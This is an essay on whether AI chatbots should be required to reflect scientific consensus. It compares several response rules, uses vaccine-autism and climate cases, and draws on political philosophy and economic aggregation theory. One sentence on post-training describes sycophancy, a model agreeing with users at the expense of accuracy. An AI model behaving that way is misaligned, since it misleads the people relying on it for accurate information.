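# Should AI systems be required to respect scientific consensus as a shared baseline?

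## What would it mean for an AI system to respect scientific consensus?

Scientific consensus is the settled collective judgement of researchers qualified on a question. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and medical researchers agree that vaccines do not cause autism, yet many people reject one or both claims. People now put such questions to AI systems, chiefly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One proposal is that developers should design these systems to reflect the consensus, or that governments should require developers to do so. People who disagree about values still have to make political decisions together, and supporters of the proposal argue that they can do so only from a shared baseline, meaning a set of factual claims they all accept before they start to argue and bargain.

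A requirement to respect scientific consensus could mean several things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Do vaccines cause autism?" Under a *reporting rule*, the system must say what the scientific consensus is whenever it bears on the question. Its answer would have to include something like "medical researchers overwhelmingly agree that they do not", but it could also describe what some parents believe, and it need not take a side. An *assertion rule* requires the system to give the consensus view as its own answer, so it would reply "no". A *prohibition rule* bars the system from producing anything that contradicts the consensus, even on request. It would still answer "no" to the direct question, but it would also refuse to write a persuasive monologue for a novelist's anti-vaccine character.

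The alternative to all of these is an *evidence rule*, under which the system states its confidence according to the evidence and treats expert agreement as one piece of that evidence. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, it might reply "almost certainly not" and give reasons. One reason would be the amount of research. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, from seven countries and covering 5.6 million people. The reply would also have to acknowledge the limits of such studies. According to CBS News, Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told reporters that no study can show that one thing does not cause another, but that a "mountain of studies" still clears vaccines.

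On this question, the four rules produce similar responses. They produce different responses when a government disagrees with the researchers, when specialists are split, or when the user wants something other than an answer.

### What counts as a consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A tip sheet for reporters from The Journalist's Resource gives a similar definition but adds that there is no fixed threshold. It quotes Teresa Myers, a climate communication researcher, who says that 99% agreement is a consensus, but a supermajority or even a majority can be one too.

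Using "consensus" loosely to mean a majority view does little harm in a newsroom, where a reporter can print the percentage, but it would do more harm in a rule for AI systems. If 55% of specialists favour one account of a disease and 45% another, a system required to assert the majority's account would hide an ongoing dispute, and its answer would reverse if a few specialists changed their minds. The narrower sense, in which qualified researchers have largely stopped treating the question as open, suits such a rule better. There will still be borderline cases that no percentage can settle.

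Consensus also applies to particular claims, not to whole fields. The social scientists Micah Altman and Philip Cohen, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Consensus science’ is under attack*, argue that expert consensus requires trained experts, common evidence and systematic deliberation, and that it can coexist with considerable disagreement. Doctors may agree on how well a treatment works on average and still make different predictions for one patient. Similarly, climate scientists agree on what is causing the warming but agree much less on how rainfall will change in a given region.

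The scientific consensus is the judgement that qualified people reach after weighing all the published literature, including outliers, weak studies and results that nobody could repeat. A claim can therefore appear in a journal without being part of the consensus. Someone who searches for a paper linking vaccines to autism will find one, such as a cross-sectional study in which parents reported autism three times as often among children who had received a hepatitis B vaccine in the first month of life. Reviewers for a US government research agency examined that study in 2014 and judged the evidence of an association insufficient.

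The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) web page *Autism and Vaccines* shows why an *official position*, meaning what a government agency or international body states on a scientific question, needs a separate name from scientific consensus. In the December 2024 version, the CDC stated that researchers had found no links between any vaccine ingredients and autism. The agency rewrote the page in November 2025. The version online in April 2026 kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk, with a footnote explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. The agency also wrote on the page that the heading's statement "is not an evidence-based claim".

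Medical bodies objected at once. The AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) called the idea that vaccines cause autism outdated and disproven. A week later, a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link, as UN News reported in *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The same committee had reached that conclusion repeatedly between 2002 and 2012, according to the WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). By the end of 2025 there were two official positions, only one of which matched the consensus.

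The split has lasted. The CDC edited its page again in July 2026 but still described the claim as not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026). In August, President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism. But the health secretary's research had produced no evidence of a link, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

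The CDC's case shows how much depends on the wording of a consensus claim. The CDC concedes that reviewers found, with high strength of evidence, no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. For the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, it cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that called the evidence insufficient to accept or reject a causal relationship. That is a real gap, but a shortage of studies that isolate one vaccine is not a sign of danger. The agency treats "not ruled out" as grounds for "not evidence-based", a standard that would disqualify nearly every statement that a medicine does not cause some disease. The defensible version of the consensus is that the evidence does not support a causal link between vaccines and autism, and that this evidence is strongest for the measles vaccine. A chatbot that claimed science had ruled out any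 contribution from any vaccine would be overstating the consensus.

### How researchers measure it

Climate change is the subject on which researchers have measured agreement most thoroughly, and they have done it in three ways.

The first way to measure consensus is to count papers. In a 2013 study, John Cook and colleagues collected 11,944 abstracts on global warming or global climate change from 1991 to 2011 and had volunteers rate each one. About 66% of the abstracts expressed no position on whether humans were causing the warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea and 0.7% rejected it. The famous 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 for papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random from a set of 88,125 and found four sceptical ones. They then searched the whole set for words that sceptical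 papers tend to use and found 28 such papers. They concluded that agreement exceeded 99%.

Most of the argument about these numbers concerns papers that state no position. Cook's team left them out of the 97%, while Lynas's team calculated agreement as a share of all publications, which counts these papers as not dissenting. Lynas's method is partly reasonable, since geologists do not restate plate tectonics in every abstract, but a paper may state no position because it is about something else. Paper counts also give more weight to people who publish a lot, and they leave out doubts that researchers never write up.

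A survey avoids the second problem by asking people directly. Krista Myers and colleagues wrote to 10,929 Earth scientists for a study published in 2021 and received 2,780 replies. Of those who replied, 91% said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. The figure was 98.7% among the 153 respondents whom the team had confirmed as climate experts, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years. The result therefore ranges from 91% to 100% depending on whom the surveyor counts as an expert. About three in four of the scientists contacted did not reply, and nobody knows whether they think the same.

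Assessment reports work differently, because the experts have to argue with one another before anyone writes down a result. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. In the procedure Bommasani describes, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses the authors for their expertise and for a spread of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors aim for reasoned agreement and do not vote. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to a scale of probabilities ("very likely" means at least 90%), and they can set out alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. In its 2021 report the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. It estimated that humans had caused 0.8 to 1.3°C of warming between the late nineteenth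 century and the 2010s, with a best estimate of 1.07°C.

This is the most useful of the three for anyone drafting a rule for AI systems, because it attaches a degree of confidence to each of many separate claims, whereas counts and surveys usually address one main question. But it is slow, with six full reports in 37 years, so it misses recent findings. Governments also approve the summary line by line, which can weaken the wording. Most fields have nothing like it, and Bommasani complains that AI policy has no body that forms a consensus at all.

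All three methods measure agreement. Whether agreement is a good guide to the truth is a further matter.

### Facts and values

"Warming is caused by humans" is a factual claim, and climate scientists are the right people to judge it, but "carbon should be taxed" is partly a value judgement. Someone can accept every figure in the IPCC's reports and still oppose the tax because it would burden poor households most, or because they give less weight to people who will live a century from now. Experts may agree on some factual questions in the dispute, such as how far a given tax would cut emissions, but their agreement would not show that the cut justifies the tax. Similarly, "this vaccine is safe" is a factual claim, but whether the vaccine should be compulsory also depends on how much liberty a parent should give up to protect other people's children.

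Altman and Cohen make much the same distinction in their Genetic Literacy Project essay. They think democratic government should choose a society's goals and balance its values, and experts should lay out possible approaches and the likely consequences of each.

In practice, expert bodies mix scientific findings with policy advice. The Journalist's Resource supports the statement that doctors overwhelmingly consider childhood vaccines safe by citing surveys in which over 90% agreed with a recommendation, that people *should* receive all recommended vaccines. Its examples of consensus statements include one from American medical colleges advising people to wear face masks. An AI system that repeated such statements in full would pass on the policy advice along with the science. The distinction is not always clear, since calling a vaccine "safe" already means judging some level of risk acceptable,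 but it is clear enough in the central cases to decide what a consensus rule should cover.

### Four rules and two further choices

All four rules are meant to prevent *false balance*, which is presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Timothy Caulfield, a professor at the University of Alberta, gives an example in Healthy Debate's *Is bothsidesism killing us?* Almost 90% of Czech doctors said they trusted the COVID vaccines and 2% said they did not, yet nearly half of the Czech public believed that only 50% of doctors trusted them. Journalists created false balance for decades by quoting one scientist and one sceptic, and a chatbot that has learned to sound neutral can do the same with a phrase like "experts disagree".

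Journalism scholars have proposed two remedies, which resemble the reporting rule and the evidence rule. The Journalist's Resource describes "weight-of-experts" reporting, in which journalists tell the audience where experts stand, and "weight-of-evidence" reporting, in which they also explain the basis for the experts' judgement.

The table shows how the rules diverge on two harder requests.

| Rule | A student wants a debate speech arguing that vaccines cause autism | A user asks about something on which specialists are divided |
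|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Writes the speech and adds what the consensus is | Has no consensus to report |
| Assertion | Writes the speech, which is not the system's own answer | May answer as it likes |
| Prohibition | Refuses | May answer as it likes |
| Evidence | Writes the speech, and gives its own estimate if the student asks | Gives an estimate and says how uncertain it is |

Only the evidence rule offers guidance in the second column, which matters because most questions people ask have no settled answer. It is also the hardest rule to follow, because the system has to weigh evidence well. And it allows the system to disagree with experts when the evidence seems to contradict them, which supporters of the other rules see as the danger.

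Whoever adopts a rule must also decide whether it is binding or an *adjustable default*, a behaviour that the system shows unless the user or the business deploying it asks for another. If an assertion rule were a default, a company that sells debate practice could switch it off. It also matters who imposes the rule. A developer can build it into a product, a customer such as a hospital can demand it in a contract, and a state can write it into law. A developer's default leaves users free to go elsewhere, while a binding prohibition from a state restricts speech. A state may also be tempted to write its own agency's position into the law in place of the consensus, which in the United States would have changed the answer about autism since November 2025. Four rules, each either binding or adjustable and imposed by one of three sources, make 24 policies, and someone who favours one of them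 may reasonably oppose most of the rest.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Any of these rules has to work through the process by which a language model, the program behind a chatbot, produces text. In *pretraining*, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The model learns from what scientists and everyone else have written about vaccines and the climate, and claims that recur often tend to influence it more. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the model using examples of good answers and scores that human raters or other models give to its attempts. A developer's written principles take effect mainly at this stage. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, can also develop here because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Two more influences apply when someone asks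 a question. Through *retrieval*, many systems search the web and add the pages they find to the text the model works from, so a question about autism may bring in the CDC's page, the WHO's review or both. The *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the developer or the deploying business places before the user's question, can tell the model to cite certain sources or avoid certain subjects. A developer can act at all of these points, but a business that rents the model usually controls only the system prompt and the choice of sources, and sometimes a little extra training.

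## Does cooperation between people with different values require agreed facts?

The case for a consensus rule rests on the claim that people who disagree about values can govern together only from a shared baseline. The argument has four steps:

1. People with different values have to make some decisions together.
2. What a person wants done depends on what they expect to happen, as well as on what they value.
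3. People with different values can therefore make these decisions on terms acceptable to each of them only if they accept the same relevant facts.
4. On technical subjects, the scientific consensus is the one set of facts that they could all accept.

If all four are right, a society needs its citizens to accept the scientific consensus, and a chatbot that millions of them consult is an obvious way to convey it.

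The first step is true of many decisions, but not all. Neighbours on a river get one flood wall or none, and a country usually sets one carbon tax. But people can make many other choices separately, and in those cases having different values may even help them. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) describes Alice and Bob, who each have one apple and one banana. Alice likes an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes a banana as much as two apples. Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple, and both are better off because their tastes differ.

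The second step is hard to dispute. Two legislators may both want as few sick children as possible and still vote differently on a vaccine mandate because one believes the vaccine causes autism. Klemens Kappel, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, calls such cases "fact-dependent policy-disagreements" in a chapter of Holst's *Expertise and Democracy* (2014). The doubtful claims in the argument are that cooperation requires accepted facts and that scientific consensus could supply them.

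### Arendt on facts and opinions

In *Truth and Politics* (1967), the political theorist Hannah Arendt gave one of the best-known defences of the view that politics needs agreed facts. She retells a story about Georges Clemenceau, who led France at the end of the First World War. When a representative of the new German republic asked him how future historians would judge who was to blame for the war, Clemenceau said he did not know, but he was certain that "they will not say Belgium invaded Germany". Historians can argue about blame indefinitely because they all accept that Germany invaded Belgium.

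Arendt expected people with different interests and passions to form different opinions, and she considered those opinions legitimate as long as they respected the facts. She wrote in *Truth and Politics* that freedom of opinion is "a farce" unless factual information is guaranteed. A government can destroy that guarantee by falsifying the record, as Soviet historians did when they left Trotsky out of their histories of the Russian Revolution. Citizens of free countries can also damage it by treating an unwelcome fact, such as Germans' support for Hitler, as one more opinion.

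Gessen, in *Lies and the Law*, applies this to the United States, where roughly half the country defends factual truth as though it were an opinion and the other half attacks it the same way. Gessen concludes that Americans are no longer engaged in politics, because they are "not making a society together". That goes too far, since Americans who disagree bitterly about vaccines still run schools and build roads together. *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* argues more modestly that when influential people show contempt for the methods of finding things out, a society in a crisis will find it difficult to reach solutions that command reasoned agreement. Its example is the broadcaster Laura Ingraham, who during COVID-19 dismissed a lack of supporting clinical trials by joking that scientists wanted a controlled study of whether the sky is blue. This claim is easier to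 defend than the claim that such solutions are impossible, but the third step of the argument needs something close to the stronger claim.

Arendt's essay also applies to less of science than people who cite it might like. She uses "fact" to mean an event that people establish through witnesses and records. She classed scientific findings with mathematics and philosophy as "rational truth", which she thought less fragile because someone later might rediscover Einstein's theory, whereas a fact that a government has erased by lying is probably gone for good. The number of children who died of measles last year is a fact in her sense. The claim that humans have caused most of the warming since the nineteenth century is closer to rational truth, because scientists infer it from physics and many measurements. Her argument therefore applies more directly to thermometer readings than to the conclusion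 scientists draw from them.

Arendt also saw a tension between truth and politics. She wrote that truth has to be acknowledged and shuts off debate, which is "the very essence of political life". Truth has a "despotic character" from the viewpoint of politics, and she warned that a philosopher who won over a ruler might set up a tyranny of truth as bad as any other. Someone who follows her could support a reporting rule, which keeps facts available to everyone, but a prohibition rule is the sort of thing she feared.

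### Rawls and science that is "not controversial"

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls started from the observation that free people will always hold many different religious and moral outlooks. He concluded that political power is legitimate only when those who hold it follow principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. Political decisions should therefore be justified by considerations that all reasonable citizens can accept, an idea he called *public reason*. A Catholic legislator, for example, should not defend a law solely by citing the Pope. On factual matters, Rawls allowed appeals to common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

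Rawls meant this rule only for fundamental political questions and for people such as officials and candidates for office, as he explained in *Public Reason Revisited*, a later restatement. He said there that the idea looks implausible when extended to the "background culture", meaning the life of churches, universities and clubs. A chatbot helping a student with an essay seems to belong to the background culture, so his rule bears more on the reasons a health department gives for a vaccine mandate than on what ChatGPT may tell a parent.

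The larger difficulty is the condition "when these are not controversial". In 1995 the political theorist William Galston asked, "controversial to whom?" If one religious group's objection makes a finding controversial, hardly any science is left, since some believers reject evolution and others prefer spiritual healing to medicine. If only scientists' objections count, the state may coerce dissenters on grounds they reject, which is what Rawls wanted to avoid. The condition also gives people a reason to dispute findings they dislike, since doing so could remove those findings from public reason. By that standard, the CDC's rewriting of its autism page made vaccine safety a less acceptable basis for law, even though it did not change the evidence.

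Karin Jønch-Clausen and Kappel examine this condition in another chapter of the Holst volume. They read "not controversial" as "widely accepted" by both scientists and the public, and they think that only a large and long-standing public dispute should count against a finding. A short campaign against a finding would therefore not disqualify it, but a sustained one could. They accept that evolution could qualify in most liberal democracies but fail to in the United States, where many people have doubted it for generations.

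They then consider and reject five reasons why citizens who reject some piece of accepted science should have to put up with its use in public reason. One is that public reason could not settle much without shared standards of evidence. They agree, but reply that this makes science useful to Rawls without showing that everyone could accept it. Another is that science is open to all in a way that private revelation is not. They reply that few people can check the evidence on climate change for themselves, while many believers find the evidence of scripture accessible.

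Three more candidates depend on what Rawls meant by a reasonable person. The first is that a reasonable person accepts well-established science by definition. But for Rawls, being reasonable is mainly a moral matter of wanting to cooperate with others on fair terms, and a creationist can want that as sincerely as a biologist. The second is that nobody can reasonably dispute settled findings. But Rawls deliberately set a low bar for what counts as reasonable, and he thought that honest people disagree because evidence is complex, concepts are vague and lives differ. The third is that respect for science might belong to the culture of democracy, as religious toleration does. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel answer that a society that abandoned toleration would give up part of what makes it a liberal democracy, while a citizen who rejects a scientific finding can still support liberal democracy wholeheartedly.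 Their 2016 article, *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, reaches the same conclusion.

Their objection concerns consistency within Rawls's theory, not the reliability of science. It does count against the claim that everyone could accept scientific consensus, at least if "everyone" includes the people Kappel describes in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021). These people seem sincere, rational and well informed, and they object to a law because they think it places misguided trust in some part of science. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel raise the possibility that both sides could refrain from using the disputed claim, but this is hard to put into practice. A town council that builds no flood defences because the hydrologists' forecast is controversial has acted as though the forecast were wrong.

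Badano and Bonotti argue in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that citizens have to share standards for judging reasons but don't have to agree on conclusions. On this view, a reason is public if other people can see, by standards they all hold, that the person giving it has made no gross error. For science, they take the standards from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who listed five things scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. They say hardly anybody rejects these standards for questions about the natural world. Creationists who reject evolutionary biology usually grant that it has some scientific support, but they give more weight to their religious beliefs.

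They also reply to the complaint that nobody outside the field can check climate science. They argue that most people could have learned to follow it if they had studied it, and that it is enough for the reasoning to be open to them in principle. They conclude that Rawls was wrong to require scientific conclusions to be uncontroversial. Climate scientists disagree about how fast the climate will change and how well particular remedies would work, so a rule that admitted only undisputed findings would exclude most of the science that legislators need.

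This is a better account of how science enters politics, but it gives a consensus rule less support than it may seem. Badano and Bonotti say explicitly that they claim only a place for science in public reason, without any privileged standing. Their test would admit a minority view among climate scientists alongside the majority view, provided that its defenders had made no gross error. People who dispute vaccine safety often say that they apply scientific standards better than the experts do, and a shared attachment to accuracy does not settle who is right. *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims* (Tyndal 2019) discusses a related question from the political theorist Andrew Reid: when should a claim count as "fixed", or beyond reasonable disagreement? Shared standards alone do not fix any particular claim, and in that respect Badano and Bonotti's position is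 closer to an evidence rule than to an assertion rule.

### Adding up values and beliefs

Economists have studied a more exact version of the problem by asking whether a society can combine its members' preferences into a single preference, as it must when it chooses one policy for everybody.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that it can, on certain assumptions. Each person has a *utility function*, which attaches a number to every outcome according to how much that person values it. Faced with a risk, people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total, called the *expected utility*. Harsanyi assumed that society chooses in the same way. He added one modest condition, that if every individual is indifferent between two options, society is too. It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of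 everyone's utilities:

society's utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight society gives it, and so on. Even if people want completely different things, society can combine their wishes coherently. They will still disagree about the weights, which the theorem does not specify. But Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everybody agrees on the probabilities. This makes it the closest thing in economics to a proof that people can manage their differences in values once they agree on the facts.

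In 1995, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin studied societies whose members can differ in both their beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and their values, expressed as utilities. He showed that when both differ, society generally cannot choose like a single rational person and also prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, unless it makes one member a dictator. Following every unanimous preference in effect requires society to add up the expected utilities that members calculate using their own probabilities. That sum can rank options differently from a calculation that uses one set of probabilities and one utility function, as a single rational person's would.

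Suppose a project will pay Ann 10 and cost Ben 10 if the river floods this year, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Ann puts the chance of a flood at 0.9 and Ben puts it at 0.1. Ann expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Ben also expects to gain 8, because he puts the chance of no flood at 0.9, so both vote for the project. If they instead agreed on any probability *p* of a flood, Ann's expected gain would be 20*p* − 10 and Ben's would be 10 − 20*p*, which sum to zero because the project only moves 10 from one of them to the other. If each had to pay an organiser 1 to set it up, they would both still expect to gain 7 under their original beliefs, but together they would be 2 poorer whether or not the river flooded.

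Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on what to do only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about what they want. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two countries that both choose war because each is confident of winning. Gilboa and colleagues describe a duel in which each man values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Each should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. Both men think it is, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

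Spurious unanimity strengthens the cooperation argument, though its supporters seldom mention it. They usually worry that disputed facts will prevent agreement, but disputed facts can also lead people to agreements they ought not to make. If a country voted unanimously for a project like Ann and Ben's, the disagreement behind the vote could stay hidden until the river rose.

The 2004 paper repairs the theory by requiring society to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes at stake. If everyone is indifferent between two options whose probabilities they agree on, society must be indifferent too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted combination of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of individual probabilities. Society can therefore combine people's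 values and beliefs coherently, although without further conditions some weights could be zero or negative.

The theorem does not require the two sets of weights to match. A town could give every resident an equal say over values and give the hydrologists nearly all the say in estimating the chance of a flood, which is the usual division of labour between voters and experts. The town could also average Ann's 0.9 with Ben's 0.1 and act on 0.5, even if Ben had never looked at the river. The theorem permits deference to experts but doesn't justify it, so the case for deference has to come from their record.

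Agreement on a probability can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes "complementary ignorance", Mongin and Marcus Pivato's name for a flaw in the 2004 repair. Suppose the town floods if and only if the river is high and the sluice gate is stuck. Ann has seen that the river is high and thinks there is a 10% chance that the gate is stuck. Ben has found the gate stuck and thinks there is a 10% chance that the river is high. They agree that the chance of a flood is 10%, but if they talked, they would learn that a flood is certain. Here, a system would do harm by reporting the agreed figure of 10% and would help by asking for their reasons.

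*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds that when people use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, one version of the unanimity condition conflicts with respecting all their tastes, even if everyone starts from the same range. Expert bodies often report ranges, as the IPCC does with terms such as "very likely", so it would not be enough for everyone to accept the IPCC's wording.

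### Deals between people who disagree about the forecast

These theorems are about whether a society can have one coherent preference. They do not rule out a bargain between two people who expect different things, and some such bargains are sound.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test for telling cooperative deals apart from bets. A deal passes if everyone it affects prefers it and if there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. Ann and Ben's project fails because no shared probability lets both of them gain. A start-up deal between Agnes and Barry passes because it does not depend on their disagreement about the company's chances. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, but she does not want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30%. He puts up $1 million in return for half of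 a possible $10 million profit, and even on his own forecast he expects to gain $0.8 million.

A flood wall can work in the same way. Suppose it costs 8 and would save Ann and Ben 20 each in a flood. Ann now puts the chance of a flood at 0.5 and Ben puts it at 0.1. If they split the cost, Ben pays 4 for a benefit he values at 2, so he refuses. Ann then offers to pay all 8 now if Ben agrees to owe her 10 if the river floods.

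| Arrangement | Ann's expected gain | Ben's expected gain | Expected gains if both put the chance of a flood at *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split the cost | +6 | −2 | 20*p* − 4 each |
| Ann pays and Ben owes nothing | +2 | +2 | Ann 20*p* − 8, Ben 20*p* |
| Ann pays and Ben owes 10 after a flood | +7 | +1 | Ann 30*p* − 8, Ben 10*p* |

Ann and Ben each expect to gain from the last arrangement, given their own forecasts. It also passes the no-betting test, since both would gain at any shared probability above about 0.27. Economists call such a deal a *contingent contract* because the payments depend on what happens later. Insurance is an everyday example. Ann and Ben can disagree about the forecast as long as they agree on how they will tell, afterwards, whether there was a flood.

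This is a counterexample to the claim that cooperation always requires agreed facts, but only under certain conditions. Ben must be able to pay, and a court or a habit of trust must make him do so. He might also hold out, because Ann would gain by building the wall alone and he would rather have it for nothing. If the wall cost 12, she would not build it alone, and the deal would still leave her with a gain of 3 and him with a gain of 1. They also share one important belief, that the wall works. If Ben thought it would leak, he would expect no benefit and a one-in-ten chance of owing 10, so he would refuse.

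### Can anyone settle climate and vaccine disputes afterwards?

Some of the climate dispute is about forecasts that can be checked against later measurements. In 2007 Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist and critic of mainstream climate science, proposed a carbon tax that would rise and fall with the temperature of the tropical atmosphere. People who expected rapid warming would expect a high tax and people who expected none would expect a low one, so both could vote for it. The two sides would still have to choose a data set in advance and write into the law who could correct it, because research groups have derived different warming trends from the same satellite readings.

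Other parts of the dispute do not fit a contingent contract. Nobody can observe the Earth as it would have been without human emissions, so a deal that paid out "if humans turn out to be the cause" would only postpone the argument. A tax that starts only after the warming occurs may also come too late, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and money cannot restore an ice sheet. Many of the people with the most at stake have not been born, so they cannot agree to the contract.

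The problem of cause is harder with vaccines. A school could agree to suspend vaccination exemptions once the county records a certain number of measles cases, and a parent who expected no outbreak would give up little by accepting that. But if a parent fears that the vaccine causes autism, examining one child cannot show what would have happened without it. Only comparisons of large groups can address that question. Dozens of studies have already made such comparisons, but they have not ended the dispute, because those who reject the result also distrust the researchers.

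A legal rule can sometimes replace the missing observation. Under a compensation programme that the US Congress created in 1986, a person who suffers an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Drug companies, parents and the government can all accept this without agreeing about each case. But it works because they accept the list, and people who disagree about the science have good reason to fight over what goes on it. Contingent deals reduce the number of facts people have to agree on, but they make it more important to accept the same referee. For most technical questions the obvious referee is a scientific body, which can serve people who doubt its forecasts as long as they trust its measurements.

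### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

People can also cooperate without a shared explanation. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 1995 about *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people settle on a particular decision while disagreeing, or saying nothing, about the deeper reasons for it. For example, three people can support the same law to protect an endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it may yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges and legislators often work this way, and that their silence about deeper reasons shows respect for one another. Some philosophers of public reason similarly hold that a law can be legitimate even if each citizen accepts it for completely different reasons. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* calls this view "convergence"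 and rejects it.

Sunstein was thinking mainly of theories and principles, but the idea extends to facts. A farmer who doubts that humans are warming the planet may welcome wind turbines for the rent, while a neighbour welcomes them for the climate. The duellists also agreed for different reasons, so a difference in reasons cannot make an agreement good or bad. The no-betting test separates the two cases. The farmer and the neighbour would both still want the turbines if the farmer came to share the neighbour's view of the climate, but at least one duellist would no longer want to fight if they came to share one view of their chances.

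Agreements of this sort are often narrow. The farmer who likes the rent may oppose a carbon tax, and may lose interest in the turbines if the rent falls. Such agreements also depend on an option that suits everybody, and for some decisions there is none. Gilboa and colleagues give the examples of a country deciding whether to use nuclear power or whether to go to war. It has to decide for all its citizens at once and act on some estimate of what will happen.

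The case for a shared baseline is strongest here, but citizens can share one without all believing it. If the wall in Ann and Ben's town were a public project, the council would have to pick one figure for the chance of a flood. Ben could think the hydrologists' figure too high and still accept that the council should use it, much as voters accept the result of an election their side lost. He would be more likely to accept its use if he could find out what the figure was, how the hydrologists reached it and what evidence would make them change it.

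## What happens in practice when the facts are agreed or disputed?

Ann and Ben always act on their expected gains, but real people often don't. Many Americans also doubt that they have a shared baseline. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, including those who lean towards each party, said that the two parties' voters disagree on basic facts. Persuasion's *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds* argues that there is less plain factual disagreement than many people fear. Either way, it matters whether agreeing on the facts would help.

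### Games with a danger point

Economists have tested this with games in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a loss. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a danger point, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

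An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, so a selfish player buys one only to avoid the €15 loss. If everyone knows the danger point is 150 chips, a group whose members buy 15 each is safe, and a player who then holds back one chip saves €0.95 but loses €15. If the danger point could instead be anywhere from 140 to 160, a group that buys 160 chips is safe, but a player who holds back one chip saves €0.95 and adds only a one-in-twenty chance of losing €15, an average loss of €0.75. Every player has the same reason to hold back. In theory, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and the results roughly matched that prediction.

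| Danger point | Groups certain to avoid the loss (of 10) | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. An earlier paper, Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did no such damage. Two sets of results appear in both papers and probably come from the same groups, so they should not count twice.

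*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a longer game with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six had ten rounds to reach a target, and members of a group that fell short lost 90% of their remaining money. When players knew that the target was $120, nine groups out of ten raised it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three out of ten raised $120. Other groups started with that same range, but a warning halfway through narrowed it to $108 to $132, and seven out of ten raised $120. With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the warned groups raised $132, the amount that would have guaranteed meeting the target.

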